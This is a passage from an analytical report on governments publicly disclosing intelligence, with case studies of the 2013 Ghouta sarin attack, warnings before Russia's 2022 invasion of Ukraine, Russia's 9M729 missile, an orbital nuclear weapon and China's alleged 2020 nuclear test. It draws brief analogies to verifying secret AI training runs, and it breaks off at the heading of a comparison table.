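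Lloyd and Postol worked from photographs and videos of the wreckage. The rocket seemed to combine a wide, blunt container with the motor of a Grad, a common artillery rocket that normally flies about 20 kilometers. UN inspectors later measured the container's capacity at about 56 liters. That much sarin weighs about 60 kilograms, nearly as much as a whole standard Grad, and the flat front added drag. Lloyd and Postol first estimated a maximum range of about three kilometers (Chivers, 2014, *New Study Refines View of Sarin Attack in Syria*) and soon lowered it to two. Åke Sellström, the Swedish scientist who led the UN inspectors, also called two kilometers "a good estimate" (Drechsel, 2014, *Bad intelligence*).

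The White House map showed the nearest ground securely held by the government as 3.6 miles (5.8 kilometers) from the impacts. So either the map was wrong about who held the closer ground, or the large rockets had not come from government territory. Lloyd and Postol concluded in the Budapest Business Journal's *How intelligent is U.S. Intelligence?* that "the entire basis for the U.S. intelligence claim is wrong."

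That conclusion went too far. The range calculation had no bearing on the intercept or the reported preparations, and it covered only Zamalka. Lloyd and Postol accepted that the smaller rockets that hit the southwestern suburbs could have come from government territory. Eliot Higgins, who later founded Bellingcat, told Chivers that a rocket with a range of just over 2.5 kilometers could have reached Zamalka from an area between Jobar and Qaboun where government forces had been active for months. Nobody had examined the motor, so the range estimate could easily have been off by half a kilometer.

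The White House document placed the launches only in "regime-controlled territory." Kerry went further and placed them in "the heart" of that territory, which proved to be the weakest part of the case. A could make the same mistake by naming one of B's data centers when its intelligence identified only the city.

### What the inspectors found

Kerry had also dismissed the UN inspectors in advance, saying they could not tell Americans anything his government had not already shared. Their report, United Nations (2013), appeared on September 16 and gave outsiders much more to check than any of the national assessments had. The inspectors had spent only seven and a half hours in the suburbs, but they took blood from 34 survivors. One laboratory found signs of sarin in 85 percent of the samples and another in 91 percent. The inspectors also published rocket measurements, results for 30 environmental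 samples, and a record of how they sealed and transported the samples. Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, welcomed the report as "even more evidence" for the American conclusion (Rice (2013), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice on the UN's Report*).

The inspectors' task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, so they did not assign blame. Russia nevertheless called the report "one-sided," while a UN spokesman called its findings "indisputable," according to *UN Says Chemical Arms Report on Syria Attack 'Indisputable'* (The Moscow Times, 2013).

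Some readers drew wrong conclusions even from this evidence. The inspectors gave compass bearings for the flight paths of two rockets. The New York Times and Human Rights Watch used them to estimate ranges of more than nine kilometers, which Lloyd and Postol's work later cast doubt on. A post on the Brown Moses Blog (2013), which Higgins ran, examined a possible launch from a military base about 9.5 kilometers west of the impacts. Bearings show direction but not distance, and the two rockets, which were of different types, might have come from different places.

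The main American finding has held up better than some of the details around it.

| American claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Rockets carried a nerve agent into the suburbs | The UN inspectors confirmed it |
| 1,429 people died | Nobody has confirmed the exact figure |
| The launches came from government territory | Possible, but hard to reconcile with the White House map for Zamalka |
| Satellites detected the launches | The data remain secret |
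| The opposition had not used chemical weapons | Unresolved: the inspectors confirmed attacks that Syria said had targeted its soldiers, but did not say who was responsible |
| The Syrian government was responsible | Later investigations support it |

Human Rights Watch (2013) had reached the same conclusion about responsibility on September 10, from witness accounts, medical symptoms and weapon remnants. In 2014, a separate UN commission found that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2020) summarized a criminal complaint that, like the White House assessment, described heavy conventional bombardment soon after the chemical strikes. The complaint also cited that assessment, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in 2023, but France's highest court annulled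 it in 2025 because he was head of state when it was issued.

### The chemical signature France published

On April 4, 2017, an air attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun killed more than 80 people. Three weeks later, the French government's *National evaluation* blamed the Syrian military. Unlike the 2013 documents, it gave a chemical reason that other laboratories could test.

Syria made sarin by mixing isopropanol, a common alcohol, with a chemical called DF. The reaction also produces acid, and according to French intelligence, Syria's weapons scientists added hexamine to stabilize the product. French experts found sarin, hexamine and a by-product called DIMP in an unexploded grenade from Saraqib, where a helicopter had dropped three objects in April 2013. They later found the same three substances in samples from Khan Sheikhoun. France argued that only the Syrian military had helicopters,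 and that the matching chemicals therefore linked it to the Khan Sheikhoun attack as well.

Any laboratory with its own sample from Khan Sheikhoun could look for the same substances. Researchers could compare the French findings with the UN results from 2013, in which one of two laboratories reported hexamine in all 17 environmental samples from the eastern suburbs of Damascus. France could publish its findings without naming whoever brought the grenade out of Syria.

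The match was not conclusive. DIMP can form whenever someone makes sarin from those ingredients, so its presence does little to identify the maker. Hexamine is more distinctive, but manufacturers also use it to make explosives, and residue could have contaminated a sample from a bomb site. Contamination is a less convincing explanation for hexamine in the liquid inside an unexploded grenade. The claim that hexamine was part of Syria's sarin recipe came from French intelligence, though Syria had declared a large stock of it to the OPCW in 2013.

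Outsiders also had to trust France about where its samples had come from. According to the UN mission's final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), inspectors relied on a government's samples only if they could verify who had held them at every stage. They could not do this for French samples from Saraqib or Russian samples from another attack. They did confirm that a woman from Saraqib had been exposed to sarin, but they used tissue from an autopsy they had watched.

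Publishing the details made it easier to catch a critic's mistake. In *French Intelligence Report Contradicts White House Intelligence Report* (2017), Postol argued that France and the United States had described different attacks. He seems to have mistaken the French map of the 2013 helicopter drop for a map of the 2017 attack, and anyone could see this by checking the date in the French text.

In October 2017, investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syria was responsible for the attack on Khan Sheikhoun. They compared the sarin with samples of DF that the OPCW had kept from Syria's declared stockpile, which were a better comparison than the Saraqib grenade. Impurities in the sarin matched that DF, which tied the attack to Syria without requiring anyone to trust French intelligence. Russia rejected the conclusion and vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

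## Warning before the event: Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

Before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the United States and Britain used secret intelligence to predict it. They also predicted the false stories Russia would tell to justify the invasion, a practice called prebunking. Unlike the 2013 assessments on Syria, which described an attack that had already happened, these were predictions that doubters could check within a few weeks.

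Two of the fullest accounts appeared in 2026. Jones wrote one for the US Army War College, using published Western sources. The Guardian based the other, which the Taipei Times republished, on interviews with more than 100 insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. Both rely heavily on people who gave the warnings and were proud of them, so the accounts' claims about what the warnings achieved need more caution than their reports of who said what.

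### From the Oval Office to Brussels

US agencies had already raised an alarm in April 2021, when Russian troops were massing near Ukraine and intelligence suggested that Vladimir Putin might use a speech on April 21 to make the case for military action. President Joe Biden called him and proposed a summit. The speech was much milder than expected, and the next day Russia announced the end of its exercises.

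Russian troops began gathering again in September. In mid-October, Biden's advisers briefed him on a much larger plan, based on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. They expected Russia to attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground would support its tanks, and to take Kyiv within days. Some officials still thought Putin was only trying to intimidate Ukraine.

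Biden's immediate goals were to deter Putin and unite NATO. At the G20 summit in Rome on October 30 and 31, he shared some of the intelligence with the British, French, German and Italian leaders. All except the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, found an invasion implausible. In early November, Biden sent CIA Director William Burns to Moscow to tell Putin what the United States knew and the consequences he would face if he invaded. Putin was at his residence on the Black Sea, so Burns spoke to him by telephone. Burns returned convinced that Putin would attack.

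In mid-November, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, took a downgraded version of the intelligence to Brussels, where she briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members and the heads of their intelligence services. According to Jones, the British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors agreed with her, while French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and whether it had enough troops to occupy the country. Others feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack.

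Biden ordered his team to share as much as it could with allies and to declassify some of the material for the public. After about a month of further briefings, the Americans and the allies who doubted them agreed that the allies could keep their own view of the intelligence but would start planning in case the Americans were right. This may have been the most useful result of the private briefings, because governments could prepare without first accepting the American assessment.

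A team of officials from several agencies proposed releasing material that might spoil Russia's military plans or propaganda, and intelligence officers decided what could safely be made public. Haines said that officials from different agencies could comment on anything "before it went out the door." Britain ran a parallel process. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) cites a British insider who saw highly classified material on his desk one day and in public the next.

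The fastest clearance took 15 minutes. At a meeting on the evening of February 22, senior US officials learned that the invasion was about to start and that Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was still in the State Department building. Two officials left the meeting, wrote a version of the intelligence they could share with him, got it approved and took it to him. US rules on tearlines allow up to 24 hours for an imminent threat.

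### What the public could check

The early releases relied mainly on satellite images and other material that was not very sensitive. From January, the two governments made more specific claims about Russian plots and showed less evidence for them. These claims were probably based on more sensitive sources.

| Release | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust | What happened |
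|---|---|---|---|
| December 3: invasion plan | Satellite photographs of units near the border | Russia planned to attack on several fronts in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops | Correct about the fronts and the season, and close on the numbers |
| January 14: false-flag plot | Almost nothing | Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own side in eastern Ukraine | Russia blamed Ukraine for incidents there in February, but no public evidence ties them to these operatives |
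| January 20 and 22: puppet government | The names of the politicians | Russia had recruited or chosen them to help run Ukraine | Untested, because Russia never took Kyiv |
| February 3: staged video | Nothing | Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity | Unresolved |
| February 11: attack possible "any day now" | The growing force | The timing | The invasion came 13 days later |
| February 17: Blinken at the UN | The troops, and Russia's public accusations against Ukraine | Russia would invent a pretext and then attack, with Kyiv among its targets | Correct |

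The White House gave the December material to The Washington Post as a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. According to this material, Russia might use 100 battalion tactical groups, its army's standard combat units, and 50 were already in place. Outsiders could look for only those 50 in commercial images, because the rest were a forecast. By February, Estonia's foreign intelligence service counted more than 150,000 troops.

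On January 28, US officials disclosed that Russia was stockpiling blood near the border. This was stronger evidence of a planned invasion than more tanks would have been, because donated blood lasts only about six weeks and an army on exercise has little use for large stocks of it. Russia could still have sent blood to make a bluff more convincing.

The claims about a puppet government were harder to judge. The United States named four Ukrainian politicians it said were working for Russia. Two days later, Britain said that Russia wanted to make Yevhen Murayev, a former member of parliament, prime minister. Murayev was a marginal figure, and many people found the idea absurd. The Taipei Times text reports that US intelligence had detailed evidence of Russian planning for a new political order in Ukraine, including lists of people to intern or execute. That report makes the general claim believable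 but doesn't confirm that Russia had settled on Murayev.

The weakest presentation was on February 3, 2022, when State Department spokesman Ned Price said Russia planned to make a video with corpses, actors playing mourners, and fake Ukrainian equipment. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. Price said he had just delivered it, and Lee answered that Price had only made "a series of allegations." Britain said its own analysis supported the claim, but it had seen most of the American intelligence on Russia, so its analysis may not have been independent.

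If Russia abandoned the video because of Price's statement, the disclosure worked, but it also meant that the best evidence for his claim never appeared. The public would have seen the same thing if Russia had only considered the idea, or if the intelligence was wrong. Dylan and Maguire describe an older example. In 1961, Britain sent troops to Kuwait to stop an Iraqi attack that British intelligence thought was imminent. No attack came, and outsiders could not tell whether the troops had prevented it.

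Predictions about timing were less accurate. On February 10, US agencies told the White House to expect an attack around February 16 or 17. According to Jones, the administration first gave a date in public, then a vaguer range, and finally stopped giving dates. Each date that passed without an attack gave doubters a reason to ignore the next warning, even though the prediction of an invasion was right.

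Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council on February 17 that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one." He acknowledged the doubters, saying he knew people remembered earlier intelligence that had proved wrong. He predicted that Russia would manufacture a pretext and hold theatrical emergency meetings before it attacked. Four days later, Putin held a televised meeting of his security council and made its members support him one by one.

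Washington and London's largest mistake was expecting Russia to take Kyiv quickly once it invaded. A US intelligence official later said that they had relied too much on Russia's own reports about its forces, which were written by people with good reason to exaggerate. The mistake affected military aid. In November 2021, Ukraine's defense minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, and the Pentagon firmly refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbor with three days to live: "You'll offer them pity, but you won't give them expensive medicines."

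### Why France, Germany and Kyiv doubted

The Iraq assessments had damaged trust in American intelligence. One European foreign minister told Blinken, "I'm old enough to remember 2003," and added that he had believed the Americans then. He also said that the Americans had warned Europe about Ukraine but asked it to take their word. American officials obscured the sources of their most sensitive material.

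Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, disagreed that this was the problem. He said the evidence was overwhelming and the Americans had not held back anything that would have changed the allies' minds. Étienne de Poncins, the French ambassador to Ukraine, gave some support to this view. He said the two sides had the same information about the troops but "differed in our analysis of what was in Putin's head."

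European analysts reasonably concluded that an invasion would fail and that Putin would therefore not order one. Russia's own estimates, which a Western service had obtained, suggested that 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight, or about four million people, far more than the assembled force could control. The analysts were largely right that an invasion would fail, but they assumed that Putin also expected it to fail, and he seems to have thought that Ukraine would collapse quickly.

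Poland doubted the warnings even though it was not soft on Russia. Its intelligence service had good sources in Belarus, north of Kyiv, and reported that many Russian troops there were new recruits short of fuel, ammunition and training. It thought they were there to draw attention from a smaller attack in the east. Poland changed its mind in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about those troops. By then, France and Germany accepted that Russia might take some military action, but they still rejected the idea of an assault on Kyiv. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv for meetings when the invasion began, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out.

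France had another reason for suspicion. Dylan and Maguire point out that the French knew the Americans and British were sharing intelligence partly to change French policy. President Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, were also trying to negotiate with Putin, and public accusations against him from their own governments would have made that harder.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had more to lose from a false alarm than any ally. He feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that this was what Putin wanted. In November, he sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake. According to Jones, Zelensky also thought that if the danger was so urgent, the United States should have sent more advanced weapons much earlier. The Americans' refusal to send more weapons made their warning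 less convincing, though they held back partly because they thought Ukraine would lose.

A senior Ukrainian official said that France and Germany were telling Zelensky the warnings were nonsense. Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, often spoke to Dmitry Kozak, a senior aide to Putin, and may have found him reassuring. But until February 21, Kozak himself apparently did not realize that Putin was going to invade.

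More evidence might not have persuaded Zelensky. In the second week of February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a message in which the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus reported that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky heard the recording and remained unconvinced. This was raw intelligence from his own government, with no American editing and no hidden source. His reaction suggests that a state can reveal a great deal and still fail to persuade an audience that has already decided the predicted event makes no sense.

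### Deterrence, unity, pretext and sources

The disclosures did not deter Putin, but Jones argues that blaming them for this "expects too much of this instrument." Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight for Ukraine, and Putin thought Russia could win quickly and survive the sanctions. Telling him his plan was known did little to change those calculations.

Jones also thinks the disclosures probably delayed the invasion by forcing Russia to change its plans. US intercepts reportedly showed that Russian officers were disturbed to see those plans made public. But no published Russian record shows a delay, and the invasion may have missed the predicted date because the American estimate was wrong. Russia may also have waited for the Beijing Winter Olympics to end on February 20, as China had reportedly asked. Dylan and Maguire leave the question to historians who may one day see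 the Russian files. They also ask whether public exposure made it harder for Putin to back down without losing face.

The allies were much more united after the 2022 invasion than after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when US intelligence officials had stopped the Obama administration from telling NATO what they knew. Burns said that the credibility of US intelligence helped cement this unity. But the invasion must have been the main cause, because nobody could still argue that Putin was bluffing. The two cases also differ in more than the use of intelligence, since the 2014 operation was smaller and Russia had denied involvement.

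Scholz's behavior suggests roughly how much the warnings could do by themselves. In December, his government was seeking a new start with Russia and calling the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline a private business project. By mid-February, after weeks of disclosures, he was warning Russia of serious consequences. But he would not publicly threaten the pipeline until Russia recognized two breakaway regions, and he kept Germany's ban on sending weapons to Ukraine until Russia invaded. The more certain benefit of the warnings was that governments had spent weeks planning sanctions and military aid, so they could act within days.

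Disclosure probably did more to deny Russia a pretext. When Russia accused Ukraine of genocide and staged attacks, many Western journalists and officials had already heard that such stories were coming. Scholz called the genocide claim "ridiculous." The disclosures made Russia's pretexts less convincing but did not stop Russia from using them. The American and British governments deserve only part of the credit, because independent researchers used public material to expose Russian forgeries quickly. Dylan and Maguire judge that the researchers needed little government intelligence to do so, though the warnings may have made them more alert.

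Harm to sources is the hardest effect to measure because neither government would announce a loss. The disclosures do not seem to have cut off the most important access before the invasion, though sources could have disappeared later. On February 23, after almost three months of public releases, the American, British and Polish services knew that Russia had given the order to attack.

Former officials may have revealed more in later interviews than the two governments did in the original releases, most of which did not explain how the governments had obtained the information. In interviews for the Taipei Times text, two people pointed to intercepts from a planning department of the Russian general staff, and a third said of the material they had seen, "No human source detected." Russia might have guessed as much, or might suspect that these remarks were meant to protect a spy.

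### The sceptics' case

David Gioe and Michael Morell, both former CIA officers, warn that disclosure can endanger sources and politicize intelligence. They advise governments to release judgments rather than raw intelligence. The Ukraine releases mostly followed this advice. That may have limited the damage to sources, but it also left Lee with nothing to check when he questioned Price.

Other veterans worried about deception. Burton Gerber, who once ran the CIA's operations against the Soviet Union, said just before the invasion that the United States had disclosed too much. If Putin knew where his government was leaking, he could plant false threats for the Americans to find and publish. John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, said that another adversary had done something like this after earlier disclosures. One planted story would have been enough to discredit many true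 ones. The invasion shows that the main warning was genuine, but it doesn't confirm the claim about the staged video.

The danger of politicization came partly from how officials chose what to release. The team working for the White House proposed releases for their expected effect on Russia. Reviewers checked them for accuracy and for risks to sources, but nobody seems to have had the job of proposing a release that weakened the case. Poland's evidence about the poor condition of the troops in Belarus would have helped the public judge the forecast that Kyiv would fall, but it had no obvious place in a campaign to expose Russian plots.

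Success can also make officials careless. A few weeks into the war, a US official told journalists that intelligence did not have to be solid before the government talked about it, because getting ahead of Putin mattered more. Other officials leaked that American intelligence had helped Ukraine kill Russian generals and sink the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Biden reportedly told his intelligence chiefs that such talk was reckless and could lead to war with Russia. Burns defended the earlier disclosures but said they should remain "the exception, not the rule."

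### Why the case was easy

Private companies sold satellite images that let anyone watch Russia's force grow to more than 100,000 troops, so the United States and Britain had to persuade people only of its purpose. The attack was also predicted to come soon. A government that doubted the warning could spend a few weeks planning for an attack without giving up much, as France and Germany agreed to do, and would then learn whether the warning was right.

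The invasion then confirmed the main prediction without exposing any sources, and people who had distrusted the intelligence in January no longer needed to know where it came from. If Putin had withdrawn his troops instead, the intelligence might have been just as accurate, but the two governments would have struggled to prove it.

A state that warned about a rival's secret training run could not count on this kind of confirmation. The run might end without any visible event. The rival could say that its engineers had used distillation and stayed below the limit, even if it released a powerful new model a few months later.

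## Proving hidden weapons work: missiles, satellites and nuclear tests

A hidden weapon can be as hard to confirm as a secret training run. Since 2014, the United States has publicly accused Russia of building a banned missile and developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, and China of conducting a secret nuclear test. Only the missile accusation won formal agreement from every NATO ally, and that took more than five years.

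### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, along with their launchers. But either side could test a missile at those ranges from a fixed launcher on land if it planned to base the missile on ships or aircraft.

The Obama administration began raising a suspected breach with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. It said Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range, but did not name the missile or say where or when the tests took place. Private analysts spent years guessing which missile it meant.

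The United States told Russia much more than it told the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), US officials gave Moscow the Russian designation for the launcher vehicle, the names of the companies involved, and the history and coordinates of the tests. The main risk was that Russia would learn how closely the United States had been watching. Russia denied any breach and kept asking for more information. US officials thought Russia wanted to find out how the United States had detected the missile.

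NATO's position changed slowly. In December 2017, the allies said only that a Russian missile "raises serious concerns." By July 2018, they said that unless Russia gave a credible answer, a violation was "the most plausible assessment."

The first important addition to the public case was the missile's name. On November 29, 2017, Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, identified it as the Novator 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats later said that Russia admitted the missile existed only after the United States published the name. Russia then argued that the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty, so the dispute was now about its range. Russia's admission may have been private at first, since The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile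 Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) dates what seems to be the first public acknowledgment to November 26, 2018.

Coats explained the range problem to journalists on November 30, 2018, in an opening statement that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher, which looked like a test of a legal short-range weapon. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly to a banned range. Russia was also testing similar legal missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had expected those tests to hide the violation.

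On this account, the United States did not need to have seen a 9M729 fly a banned distance from a truck to show a violation. As The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) pointed out, a missile that had already flown that far broke the treaty as soon as Russia put it on a mobile ground launcher.

Readers still had to trust Coats's claim that both sets of tests used the same missile. He released no flight dates, exact distances or tracking data. He said Russia had refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. If Russia had been developing a version for ships, it could have said so, which made its silence more telling than an ordinary refusal.

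### What persuaded the allies

On November 27, three days before Coats's public explanation, the Dutch foreign and defense ministers told their parliament that Dutch intelligence had independently confirmed the missile's development and introduction. They published no evidence, but a second country was now relying on its own sources rather than just repeating an American briefing.

NATO's foreign ministers announced their finding on December 4. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said "all Allies have concluded" that Russia had fielded the missile, and the allies agreed that it violated the treaty. The *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*, published by the UK government, called this a "material breach."

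NATO's declaration that Russia had breached the INF treaty may have had more to do with Donald Trump's announcement in October that he would leave the treaty than with Coats's evidence. Coats had just described the tests and was due to brief NATO defense and intelligence officials that week, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. But the Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* reported that allies led by Germany pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo for a last attempt at diplomacy, and that NATO "in turn" declared Russia in breach. Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. An ally that wanted to save the treaty had a reason to avoid declaring a breach before Trump's announcement, because the declaration might help Washington justify leaving. Once he had made the announcement, the ally could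 offer the declaration in exchange for a delay.

Disclosing the missile's name therefore had the clearest documented effect, because it led Russia to change its story. Dutch intelligence persuaded the Dutch government. Coats's account of the tests made the accusation much easier to understand and defend in public, but no published evidence shows that it changed a particular ally's mind. Germany and others may have learned the same facts earlier in private briefings, or they may have changed their positions mainly because of the bargain with Pompeo.

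On January 23, 2019, Russia displayed what it said was a 9M729 launch canister and its launcher near Moscow. Russian officers said the missile could fly at most 480 kilometers, and that it was longer than an older, legal missile because it carried a bigger warhead. The United States and several major allies stayed away. Attending would have settled little, because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its canister. NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply* (2019) repeated the finding on February 1 that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the United States left the treaty in August.

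Better evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Ukraine has an interest in making the claim, and Russia could have changed the missile after the treaty ended. But a flight of that length would be very hard to reconcile with the maximum range of 480 kilometers that Russia had announced.

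Russia kept the missile despite the disclosures and, according to Coats, had fielded several battalions by late 2018. The American campaign got NATO members to agree on the facts but did not save the treaty.

### The nuclear weapon for use in orbit

The White House did not choose when the public learned about Russia's anti-satellite weapon. On February 14, 2024, Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, warned of a "serious national security threat" and asked President Joe Biden to declassify all information about it. Turner did not say what the threat was, but his committee had offered the intelligence to all House members in a secure room. Within hours, journalists reported that it concerned a Russian nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

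The next day, as officials briefed senior members of Congress, White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. He declined to say whether it was nuclear, but he said it would violate the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, so reporters could infer that it was. He also said intelligence officials had serious concerns about declassifying the material broadly and had wanted to start with private diplomacy. Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised the matter with the Chinese and Indian foreign ministers in Munich a few days later. Vladimir Putin denied that Russia planned to put nuclear weapons in space.

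On April 24, the UN Security Council voted on an American and Japanese resolution that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for placement in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The 13 included undecided states such as Algeria, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone, but the resolution did not accuse Russia of anything, so a government could vote for it without believing the American intelligence.

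Russia's veto was not proof either, since Russia said the resolution should have covered all weapons in space. In May, Russia proposed its own text, which received seven of the nine votes it needed. Seven members opposed it and one abstained.

US officials gave outsiders something to check only after the April vote. On May 3, Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart described a Russian satellite in an unusual orbit with high radiation. Russia said it was testing electronics there, but Stewart said the radiation was too weak for the kind of test it described. Analysts soon identified the satellite as Cosmos-2553, which Russia had launched in February 2022. Anyone with tracking data could confirm the orbit, and radiation experts could assess Stewart's argument. This evidence gave them a reason to doubt Russia's explanation but could not show that Russia was building a bomb.

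The accusation was also about something Russia might do later. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, still said that Russia had "begun developing" the system and that it would violate the Outer Space Treaty "if ever deployed."

### China's alleged test in 2020

DiNanno made that remark in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. The speech is in the Conference's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). The main news in the speech was his claim that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* called this the first direct American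 accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling," or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock. The claim was plausible, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried the method. It also made the accusation harder to disprove, because a weak seismic signal could come from a large explosion.

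The organization that monitors the test ban responded the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify tests with yields of about 500 tons of TNT or more.

On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he traced to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site about 450 miles away. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He declined to tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence. In Geneva six days later, he used a weaker phrase, "probable explosion," according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

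After the United States gave a time, outsiders knew where to look in the records. The CTBTO reported that its network had detected two very small events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart, and published estimated coordinates for both. It said the events were far too weak for anyone to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

Ben Dando, head of seismology at the Norwegian monitoring organization NORSAR, told NPR that the ratio between different kinds of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so he could not rule out a natural event. He estimated that a nuclear test would have had a yield of perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons and possibly even a kiloton if China had used decoupling. The last ten documented Lop Nur tests had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the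 weakest of them would have shaken the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) used a more sensitive method. He searched three days of monitoring data for weaker signals similar in shape to those from 76 earlier events in the region. He found 30 events, 12 of them on June 22. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested mining and other industrial work. He did not identify any as a test. His method works best on events that resemble earlier ones nearby, so it might miss an unusual explosion at a new site.

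Satellite images did little to show whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial photographs of the site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in those tunnels without leaving visible signs.

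The most sympathetic outside assessment, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from the German foreign policy institute SWP, called the evidence inconclusive but said Germany should take the accusation seriously. It put the US estimate of the yield at 10 tons and calculated that the true yield would be at least 200 to 400 tons if China had used decoupling. SWP argued that such a large yield pointed to a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are smaller. This argument is partly circular, since the yield is large only if China used decoupling, and China would have had little reason to hide a small legal experiment that way.

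SWP also suggested that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the blast. That could explain the 12-second gap, but the CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart. Location estimates for such weak events can have large errors, so a collapse is still possible. The United States should at least explain how its "single" explosion relates to the two events in the CTBTO's data.

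### Why the test was hard to prove

The long delay made the claim harder to check. Unnamed officials quoted in Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse* linked DiNanno's claim to internal reports that had circulated in Washington in 2020. An underground test can leak radioactive xenon, but most of it decays within weeks, so it was too late to look for it in 2026. The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

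The timing also made the American motive look suspicious, because Trump had called in October 2025 for nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. China called the accusation a pretext for American tests. China's own record also raised doubts. Yeaw said it had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site.

On February 17, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed the US claim. US officials had by then met repeatedly with partners, including France and Britain. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that Yeaw acknowledged some countries might not trust American assessments and said he believed "more will be coming." They predicted that the Non-Aligned states, a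 large group that includes many undecided governments, were "certain not to criticize China based on US claims." In 2025, the United States had cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the test-ban treaty, which made it awkward for Washington to accuse others of breaking the ban.

The accusation may have had more effect on China than on these governments. By September 2026, the two countries were holding confidential talks about China's arsenal and the suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October that Washington was pushing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. Such visits could produce better evidence than another speech. The accusation may not have caused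 the talks, though, because China's growing arsenal gave the United States reason enough to seek them.

### Comparing the three accusations

| | 9M729 missile | Orbital weapon | 2020 nuclear test |
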